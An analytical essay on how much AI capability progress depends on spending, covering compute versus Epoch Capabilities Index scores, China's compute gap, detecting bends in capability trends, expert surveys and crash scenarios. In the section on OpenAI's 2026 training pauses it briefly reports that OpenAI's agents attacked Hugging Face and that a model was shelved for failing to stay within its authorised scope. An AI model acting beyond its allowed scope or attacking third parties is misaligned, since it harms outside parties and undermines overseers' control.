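GPT-5 probably used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, yet it scored 12 ECI points higher. Based on the slope used earlier (6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute), it should have scored about 11 points lower.

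Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the gain to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods behind reasoning models let a developer who spends $20 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training match a model that had needed $200 million of initial training and the same amount of post-training.

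OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and practice material than it had time for, with rivals pressing it to release something soon. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use a large part of the budget.

OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who looked only at the final training run would conclude that less compute had produced a better model, and would miss that research spending and capability rose together.

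The choice of endpoint also changes how important compute appears. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training compute roughly tripled and the ECI rose 24 points. At the same slope, the extra compute explains about 7 of those points, less than a third. Mertens and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly because their series ended with GPT-4.5, a very large model that came just before OpenAI changed direction. More generally, the largest training runs often didn't produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs grew 5x a year.

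A developer's capex can be a poor guide to its models' training compute and capabilities, as Meta's case shows. Meta has been among the four largest spenders, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 12 points below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. Meta trained Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so high capex hadn't led to a large training run for this model. Llama 4 Behemoth, a much bigger model, didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models either. Muse Spark, which followed in April 2026, scored 155, within three points of the best model then available, but its training compute is unknown.

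xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best case for a simple link between money and capability. Its Colossus 1 data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and of 200,000 by the following February, according to Epoch AI. Between Grok-2 and Grok 4, xAI increased training compute about 17-fold. At 6.5 points per unit of log compute, that predicts a gain of 18 points, and the actual gain was 17. The close match is partly luck, since xAI's methods changed as well. Still, a newcomer that bought a great deal of compute drew level with OpenAI's best released model in July 2025. A month later, OpenAI passed it with GPT-5, using perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

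DeepSeek's R1 is a stronger counterexample. It was released a month before GPT-4.5 and achieved about the same ECI score with less than 1 per cent of the training compute. But unlike GPT-4.5, R1 was a reasoning model, so much of the difference comes from the same change in training methods that helped GPT-5. OpenAI had already released a better reasoning model, o1, in December 2024.

### China's compute gap and capability gap

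Chinese developers as a group have had much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. It also estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

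The gap also shows in the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), which is based partly on satellite images, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100 equivalents, after two new buildings opened between May and August 2026. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A Google site in the US had reached 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger was about two years behind the largest American sites.

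On current plans, Horinger will fall further behind. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, 1.7 times its August 2026 capacity. The capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months, and at that pace it would grow sixfold over the same period.

Chinese companies couldn't close this gap just by raising their budgets, because US export controls limit the chips and manufacturing equipment they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei obtained smuggled high-bandwidth memory equal to ten times its expected domestic supply, Epoch AI calculates that it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the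 best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A related measure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Chinese developers often publish, with closed ones. The best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported that this gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

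Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. If the same were true of the ECI estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

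Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, and say that DeepSeek's R1 never did such valuable work. So Chinese developers seem to be following the frontier in commercial use as well as on benchmarks.

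The compute gap could be smaller than it looks. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the industry discloses little. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. But there is also a large gap in spending by individual companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

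### What followers get from others' spending

A follower can read published research, hire people who have worked for a leader and study how a leader's products behave. It can also copy a better model through distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's outputs. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to copy how it reasons. Generating training data this way costs far less than working out how to build a model that can produce it.

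The earlier worked example gives a rough test of how much this matters. Suppose the leaders' compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3.5x a year, and a follower always has a seventh of their compute. If the follower had to discover every method itself, its research would lag by as much time as its compute, and its models would trail by about 19 months. If it learned the leaders' methods immediately, its models would trail by about nine months, because it would lack only the compute. The actual average is seven months, much closer to nine than to 19. The comparison is crude because national totals don't show how much compute the best Chinese developer has for training, but it suggests that most useful methods reach followers quickly.

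Leading developers can also learn from developers with smaller budgets. DeepSeek published details of its techniques, which American developers could then use with far more compute. Frontier models can therefore improve through research that isn't counted in any leading developer's spending.

Companies are even harder to compare using public spending figures. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Ranking companies by capex would put many developers of the best models near the bottom. Ranking them by training cost is rarely possible, because developers keep those figures secret and Epoch AI has no estimate for most leading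 models released since late 2025.

Comparisons between developers would face reverse causation even if spending were recorded perfectly. Earlier success can attract investment, so part of big spenders' apparent advantage could come from that success, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of money. Imitation would make the comparison understate how much money it takes to advance the frontier, because developers that copy existing methods can spend less.

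### A cut by one developer and a cut by all

A follower that slows its spending alone can still learn new methods from other developers, but if all developers slow together, there may be fewer new methods to learn. The table continues the example of a follower with a seventh of the leaders' compute. It first shows the case where better methods depend on the leaders' experiments, then the case where they would arrive at the same pace regardless.

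| | Methods depend on leaders' experiments | Methods arrive anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag before any cut | 9 months | 9 months |
| Follower's final slope if only its own compute growth halves | 75% | 75% |
| Final slope for everyone if all compute growth halves | 50% | 75% |

The two explanations predict the same lag, and the same effect when a single developer cuts spending. Their predictions differ only when every developer cuts, which hasn't happened. A forecaster who applied the 75 per cent figure from a company that had slowed alone to a general slump could therefore underestimate the slump's effect by half.

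Export controls come closest to an experiment, because they limited China's compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of Chinese models. But the limits applied to only one country and were incomplete, and American developers kept producing methods and models that Chinese developers could copy. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, Chinese models should trail by more in 2027 and 2028. If they don't, that will be evidence that followers need even less compute than their record so far suggests, but it won't show that the leaders could have made the same progress with less.

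The leaders would also lose their advantage fairly quickly if they alone stopped increasing their spending. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a developer can't hold a market advantage for long with a fixed level of capability. Once followers caught up, they would have to pay for more of the research themselves to go further. That would be harder for Chinese companies, because the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

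Low-priced followers may help cause a spending cut. Open models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for routine work, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Each customer who switches leaves the leaders with less revenue to pay for the next model, which the followers would also have learned from.

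## Capability records: whether a bend is there and how long it takes to see one

Comparisons between developers can't show what would happen if all of them cut spending together, so a forecaster would have to look for that effect in the capability record. So far the record contains one clear bend, around 2024, when scores began to rise faster during a spending boom.

Epoch AI dated this bend using the ECI scores of 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines joined at a break date, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

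| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also used measures that penalise the extra complexity. On the stricter measure, two lines were favoured by a factor of 5.7, and they did better than one line in about 80 per cent of resampled versions of the data. That is fairly good evidence of a speed-up given only 17 data points, but the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are much less reliable, though its conclusions barely changed when it left them out.

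Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in the same year. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data gives a smaller speed-up of 40 per cent, in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 METR lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days is probably too short.

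The two measures agree well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year means a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year means a doubling every 3.9 months.

METR's measurements become less precise as models improve, because its suite has few very long tasks. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the faster pace. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since METR gives them all the same tasks. But the results depend on which tasks METR uses, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR revised them in January 2026. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current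 tasks. Unless METR adds longer tasks, this series won't be much use for spotting a slowdown in 2027.

### Eight curves on four measures

A speed-up can be described by several kinds of curve besides a line with one break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were a line with an optional break, four smooth upward curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

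Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. A close fit to past data therefore did not by itself improve a flexible curve's score.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The choice matters for forecasting because two straight lines imply that the speed-up is over and the new pace is steady, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress is still accelerating. The separate lines also benefited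 from hindsight, because by 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models were worth treating separately.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, whereas developers have concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on other settings. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a bend.

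WeirdML scores are also fairly insensitive to changes in general capability. Epoch AI estimates that a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Noise therefore hides a change in general capability more easily on WeirdML. The lack of a speed-up there raises only some doubt about how general the acceleration was.

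### The ECI up to late 2026

With data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that record ECI scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The recent rise has been steady, at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By the middle of 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown or a further acceleration.

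Someone could easily have mistaken the following summer for a slowdown. No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and the end of August. On 1 September the record was 162.5 and the trend line was at 165.2, a difference of about ten weeks of progress. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, slightly above the line.

Epoch AI then moved the ECI to a Bayesian model. Its *Our latest work* lists a report on the change, dated 4 November 2026. The new method estimates a range of plausible scores for each AI model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90 per cent interval.

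This should make the margins of error more trustworthy, but it also makes old and new figures harder to compare. Even under the old method, new results could shift the scores of models already rated. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, puts the current record at 174 and GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 for GPT-4 in Epoch AI's September data. If the lower score comes from the new method and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still fixed at 130, growth between March 2023 and June 2024 rises from about 3 to about 6 points a year. The 2024 speed-up would then look smaller, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

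For the same reason, 174 is not evidence of a new acceleration. The two versions of the index may not share a scale, and even if they do, 174 is just inside the range of 165 to 175 extrapolated from the September trend for early December.

### When the break happened

The interval for Epoch AI's break ends in August 2024, before reasoning models arrived in September. Ho and colleagues also found a break around April 2024, several months too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

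The analysts' fitting method can explain most of this. They required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit could not show a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-mini. A fit that forces the lines to meet would therefore show a jump in September 2024 as a bend that spring.

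Still, progress seems to have sped up before reasoning models arrived. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Part of that contrast comes from starting the series at GPT-4, which was well ahead of its rivals and whose score is uncertain by about five points either way. But 11 points a year isn't far below the pace of the reasoning models. If the slow year after GPT-4 was a lull, less of the later speed-up needs a special explanation.

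### Whether spending explains the bend

The timing suggests that money may have helped. Capex rose in 2023, sales of AI chips grew about sixfold, and many of those chips could have been running by early 2024.

However, larger training runs do not convincingly explain the speed-up. In the proportional model, a 1.85x speed-up would require training compute growth to rise from 5x a year to almost 20x, but it stayed at roughly 4x to 5x.

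Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, with only about 30 per cent more compute than GPT-4. Its time horizon was 19 minutes, compared with 5 for GPT-4. Training compute grew about 11,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while the horizon grew roughly 130-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute only tripled, but the horizon grew 26-fold. The compute figures for closed models are rough, but no plausible error would reverse that comparison.

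Spending could instead have sped up progress through experiments, since researchers who suddenly get several times as many chips should make discoveries faster for a while. In the worked example, half of that effect fades in about seven months, so little of the boost from a 2023 surge should have remained by mid-2026. But the ECI was still rising as fast then as in 2025.

To sustain the new pace, experimental compute would have had to keep growing faster than before, and there isn't good evidence that it did. OpenAI's research and development compute roughly tripled in 2025, which is no faster than the long-run rate. If reasoning methods could only have been discovered with the chips bought in 2023, my reading of the dates favours the sceptics too much.

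 Without that hardware, OpenAI might have found them later or not at all, and no trend line can rule this out.

### A new method, a new use of money, or a flattering test

Epoch AI favours reasoning models as the explanation, but describes them as several overlapping changes. Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per answer, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. A single invention would easily explain the 4.7-point jump, but would explain the steeper slope less well, because a lasting increase in pace needs continuing improvements.

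Reinforcement learning could have provided that supply. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that developers could expand it faster than their total budgets only while it was a small part of them. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 10 per cent as much compute as initial training for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and between 10 and 100 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 three months later. If Kokotajlo is right, the steep trend depends more on spending than the record suggests, and it should become less steep even without a slump in spending. It had not done so by June 2026.

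Greater computing power at the time of use probably contributed as well. Five of the 13 records since September 2024 belong to OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing power on each answer. The Pro versions outscored the ordinary ones by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The record rose 11.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 made up about a quarter of that. The exact share is uncertain because the intervals for the two versions overlap. But a developer short of chips would find it expensive to offer this part of the gain to many customers.

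The acceleration may instead reflect benchmarks that favour whatever developers have been training. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain why the ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024. People choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind, so agreement between two such measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

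Epoch AI's tests of real work give this objection some weight. In November 2026 it tested six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two at the top of the ECI. But one round of tests can't show whether practical usefulness also began to improve faster in 2024. That would require results on the same tasks going back to 2023.

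Reinforcement learning and greater use of compute per answer seem the best supported of these explanations. An unknown part of the speed-up is confined to work that computers can check. Neither method required total spending to grow faster in 2024, but slower spending growth later could still limit gains from both.

### How long a bend takes to show

Suppose that the slope changes and a forecaster fits a new line to the records that follow. The precision of that line depends on how many records there are, how far they scatter around it and how long a period they cover. If N records are spread evenly over T years with a scatter of σ points, the standard error of the slope is about

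σ√12 / (T√N)

The √12 comes from the standard deviation of evenly spaced dates, which is T/√12. More time helps because it lengthens the line and brings in more records.

With a scatter of 2 points and eight records a year, six months of records give the estimated slope a standard error of 6.9 points per year. That is nearly as large as the drop from 15 to 7.5 points per year that a halving would cause. After a full year of records, the standard error falls to 2.4 points per year, and the halving is easy to detect.

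These assumptions are reasonable but slightly pessimistic. The 13 reasoning records arrived at a rate of 7.5 a year and scatter by about 1.2 points around their line. Epoch AI's prediction band, which also allows for errors in the scores, implies a scatter of roughly 1.7 points.

The table shows how many months it takes to detect a drop from 15 points a year. In the first column of results, the true change equals two standard errors, a common threshold for detection. A forecaster would still miss it half the time, because the measured change is as likely to be below the true one as above it. The other columns show the months needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

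| Fall in slope | Two standard errors, scatter 2 | Four-in-five chance, scatter 2 | Four-in-five chance, scatter 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 14 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 17 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 33 months | 24 months |

The theory predicts a slowdown of 73 per cent if spending stays flat for a long time, and most models predict one of between 25 and 50 per cent if compute growth halves. A forecaster should therefore notice an extreme slowdown within a year of its full effect on capability, but could easily miss a moderate one for a year and a half.

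In practice, seeing a bend would take longer than the table shows. The table assumes the old slope is known exactly, but that slope is estimated from only 13 records. With a scatter of 2 points, allowing for the error in that estimate means a 20 per cent fall takes about 22 months to detect rather than 17. Forecasters also usually don't know the date of the break, and anyone who tries many dates will eventually find one that looks convincing. Raising the threshold from two standard errors to three to guard against this would lengthen all the times in the table by about 31 per cent.

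The records are also less independent than the formula assumes. OpenAI models set ten of the 13, and some of these came from two versions of the same model, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If eight records a year carry only as much information as four independent ones, detection takes 26 per cent longer. A slowdown would delay detection further, because models that improve more slowly set fewer records.

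Ho and colleagues detected changes much faster in simulated data. At moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed. On the real data it found a 1.95x speed-up in 2024, just short of their 2x threshold, so it would have missed the one bend that most analysts now accept. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

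The simulations support the formula on the effect of noise. Eight times as much noise made detection take 4.1 times as long, and the formula gives 4. The size of the acceleration affected detection time less than the formula implies, perhaps because the detection method looks for a fixed ratio between the two slopes.

Noise may increase as models approach perfect scores. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a model's ECI is uncertain by about 0.75 points at a score of 50 per cent and about 4 points at 95 per cent. The full index should lose precision more slowly because it draws on many benchmarks and Epoch AI keeps adding harder ones. If its scatter doubled from 2 to 4 points, a halving would take 14 months instead of nine to reach two standard errors.

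All of these times are counted from when capability growth changes, which happens only after the lead time between a change in spending and its effect on compute. Suppose developers cut their bookings in December 2026 and the cut took 12 to 18 months to reach their compute, as it would at Anthropic. Even if the capability trend then halved immediately, the change would not reach two standard errors until between September 2028 and March 2029. A 20 per cent fall would take until between mid-2029 and spring 2030. Research would also slow gradually, which would push these dates back further.

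### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons, which might seem to offer a quicker test. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

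These pauses have one advantage as evidence, because OpenAI didn't stop training out of disappointment with its models' progress, but they were far too short. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is worth about 0.6 ECI points, half the usual scatter of a single record. Even if the old trend were known perfectly, detecting a shift that small would take about 17 later records with a scatter of 1.2 points, or 48 with a scatter of 2. At eight records a year, that means waiting about two years or six years, respectively.

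Other developers didn't stop either. The ECI record belongs to whichever company has the best model, so Anthropic or Google could have kept it rising while OpenAI made no progress. OpenAI could also use the idle chips for other work, and its researchers could go on analysing earlier results. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two highest-scoring models on the index. The pauses may still have slowed OpenAI, since it may have done much of the work on that model before they began.

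A cancelled release also leaves a gap in a chart of public models, even though the developer has already built the model and learned from it. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

A three-month halt by every leading developer would be easier to see, because it would set the record back by nearly four points. It would still be a poor guide to the effects of a spending slump, because the developers would keep their chips, staff and budgets and could resume at the old pace. The most likely result is a delay with no lasting bend. In a slump, they would keep training without interruption, but their stock of chips would grow more slowly each year.

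## Expert surveys and the record of earlier forecasts

OpenAI's pauses were too short to show what a long fall in spending would do, and no example of a longer pause exists. In its surveys, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has instead asked AI researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with less of each input.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17 per cent) responded, and each saw only some of the questions. Each question about inputs to AI progress described a change and asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

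| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hardware | Falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half the effort on larger and more available datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half the budget, in universities and companies | 35% |
| Researcher effort | 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000 | 25% |

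If hardware and algorithms each supplied part of past progress and their effects added up, halving the growth of both could have reduced that progress by at most 50 per cent. The two medians add up to 110 per cent, so they can't be shares of a total.

The funding question describes a level shift, because the budget is half as large throughout the decade. In the worked example, that delays progress by 6.6 months, or about 6 per cent of a decade's progress on a logarithmic scale. But it halves the time horizon at the end of the decade, which is a 50 per cent loss when measured in hours. The median answer of 35 per cent lies between the two, and the question doesn't specify which scale to use.

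The answers on funding and hardware are consistent. If halving funding leaves 65 per cent of the progress, halving it twice should leave about 42 per cent. In the hardware question, a dollar ends up buying a quarter as much computing power, and the median answer was that 40 per cent of the progress would remain. The match could be a coincidence, but it would make sense if respondents were thinking about how much computing power researchers could afford. None of the questions covers what would have happened if funding had grown more slowly, which matters much more in the theory than a one-off halving.

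### Later survey rounds

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next round, from autumn 2023, which had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and a response rate of 15 per cent. Respondents again expected slower falls in hardware costs to reduce AI progress the most. Researcher effort again ranked near the bottom, but so did algorithms, which had been in joint second place in the previous round. Nothing about the previous decade had changed enough in one year to explain algorithms' fall in the ranking.

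Individual answers varied widely for every input. Grace and colleagues also found more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. They read the fairly even results as evidence against the idea that cheap computing drives most progress, but this evidence is weak because the answers depend so much on how people interpreted the question.

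AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article in Portfolio, gives the number of analysed responses as 1,580 and the response rate as 10 per cent. It covers results on dates and risks but not on inputs. AI Impacts may well have asked about inputs again, since its *FAQ* describes the questions as almost entirely the same from year to year, but the answers would be nearly two years old and predate most of the spending boom.

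The latest round probably underrepresents people at the leading developers, because their companies now publish less at these venues. Those people also know best what their teams would do with half the chips.

Small changes in wording can change survey answers by decades. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The questions about inputs are harder still, because respondents must estimate how a past decade would have gone with different inputs. Their answers support the view that money, hardware and people all mattered, but aren't precise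 enough to show whether halving compute growth would leave 50 or 75 per cent of the earlier rate of progress.

The date forecasts are even less informative about a slump. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and some may have taken that to rule out a collapse in funding. It would be more useful to ask each respondent for two dates, one if capex halves and one if it keeps growing. Published forecasts of that kind are rare. The AI Futures Project estimates that stopping compute growth in 2027 would delay the Automated Coder by nine years, but that estimate comes from a model rather than a survey.

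### Would a market crash delay AI?

People who have argued about a possible crash in AI stocks mostly disagree about whether falling share prices would reduce investment, and for how long. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, discussed this with a reader in the comments on his post about such a crash. The reader argued that a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on rapid growth in compute and a growing number of researchers, and both require growing investment. By contrast, the reader said, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would have done the iPhone little harm.

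Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought shares could crash without investment falling much, because the largest technology companies earn steady revenue even in bad times. He added that this argument was more plausible when he first wrote the post, before companies borrowed so much and capex grew so large relative to revenue. The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 weaken his argument further, since only one of the four largest spenders still generated more cash than it spent.

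Todd also argued that companies have already paid for much of the coming growth in compute. If they cut capex now, the effect might take a couple of years to appear, and by then better models might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that a spiral of falling investment and disappointing models was less likely. The lead times support Todd's claim about the delay. It is less certain that investors would come back, because they may care more about revenue than capability, and OpenAI's revenue fell short in 2026 while its models kept improving.

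*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written soon after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, argues that a crash would also change how developers spend their money. Investors would demand profits, so developers would move people and compute from research to products. Funding for AI systems that do AI research would fall most, because such systems earn nothing until they lead to something much bigger. The essay predicts that this kind of pressure will force companies to focus on making money within 12 to 18 months.

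Developers did earn far more over the next 18 months, but without cutting research. Anthropic, for example, rapidly increased its revenue and its spending on compute. The essay had predicted that the money would be in customer service and similar office work, which would pull developers away from building better AI programmers. Coding turned out to be one of the most valuable products, so the same work served customers and sped up research. The essay also called the financial side of *AI 2027* somewhat unrealistic, including a rise in data-centre investment to half a trillion dollars a year by spring 2026. The four largest companies' capex forecasts for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, although not all of that is for AI.

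None of this tests the essay's main claim, because the market didn't fall sharply until autumn 2026. If investors now insist on profits, developers may have to choose between products and research after all.

In the comments, one reader doubted that OpenAI could become profitable by changing its products, and thought its main option was to cut research spending. Another expected advanced AI to survive a crash inside profitable companies such as Google, or with government money, since neither the United States nor China would want to lose the race. That seems likely, but to keep progress on its old path in the worked example, whoever took over the funding would have to spend 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. If a government matched last year's budget and held it there, it would prevent a collapse, but progress would still slow considerably.

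If shares crashed because investors had seen that new models were disappointing, a forecaster should expect slower progress even before any data centre was cancelled. Anyone who treats a fall in share prices as evidence of slower progress should also have treated the earlier rise as evidence of faster progress.

### OpenAI's compute trend and its critics

People have been predicting since 2018 that AI developers would soon be unable to afford further growth in compute. That year, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three months since 2012, or growing more than tenfold a year. It gave this as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems.

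Compute didn't keep growing that fast, probably because developers had used up the spare hardware that made the early growth possible. If training runs had grown tenfold each year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, almost 90 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Capability still advanced a great deal, so OpenAI's general warning proved more accurate than its trend line. Someone who correctly predicted the slower growth in compute and lowered their capability forecast in proportion would probably have underestimated progress.

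The researcher Ryan Carey replied to OpenAI that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on AI Impacts' blog, Garfinkel agreed and added that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they realised. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and AI at that point to be less impressive than people hoped.

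Carey and Garfinkel were right that tenfold yearly growth couldn't last, but progress did not become disappointing. Compute still grew 4x to 5x a year, and better methods added more than Garfinkel allowed for, as the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 showed. His inference about low returns to compute was reasonable for the years he had data on. He was wrong to project those returns forward, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning later changed how much capability a developer could get from the same training run.

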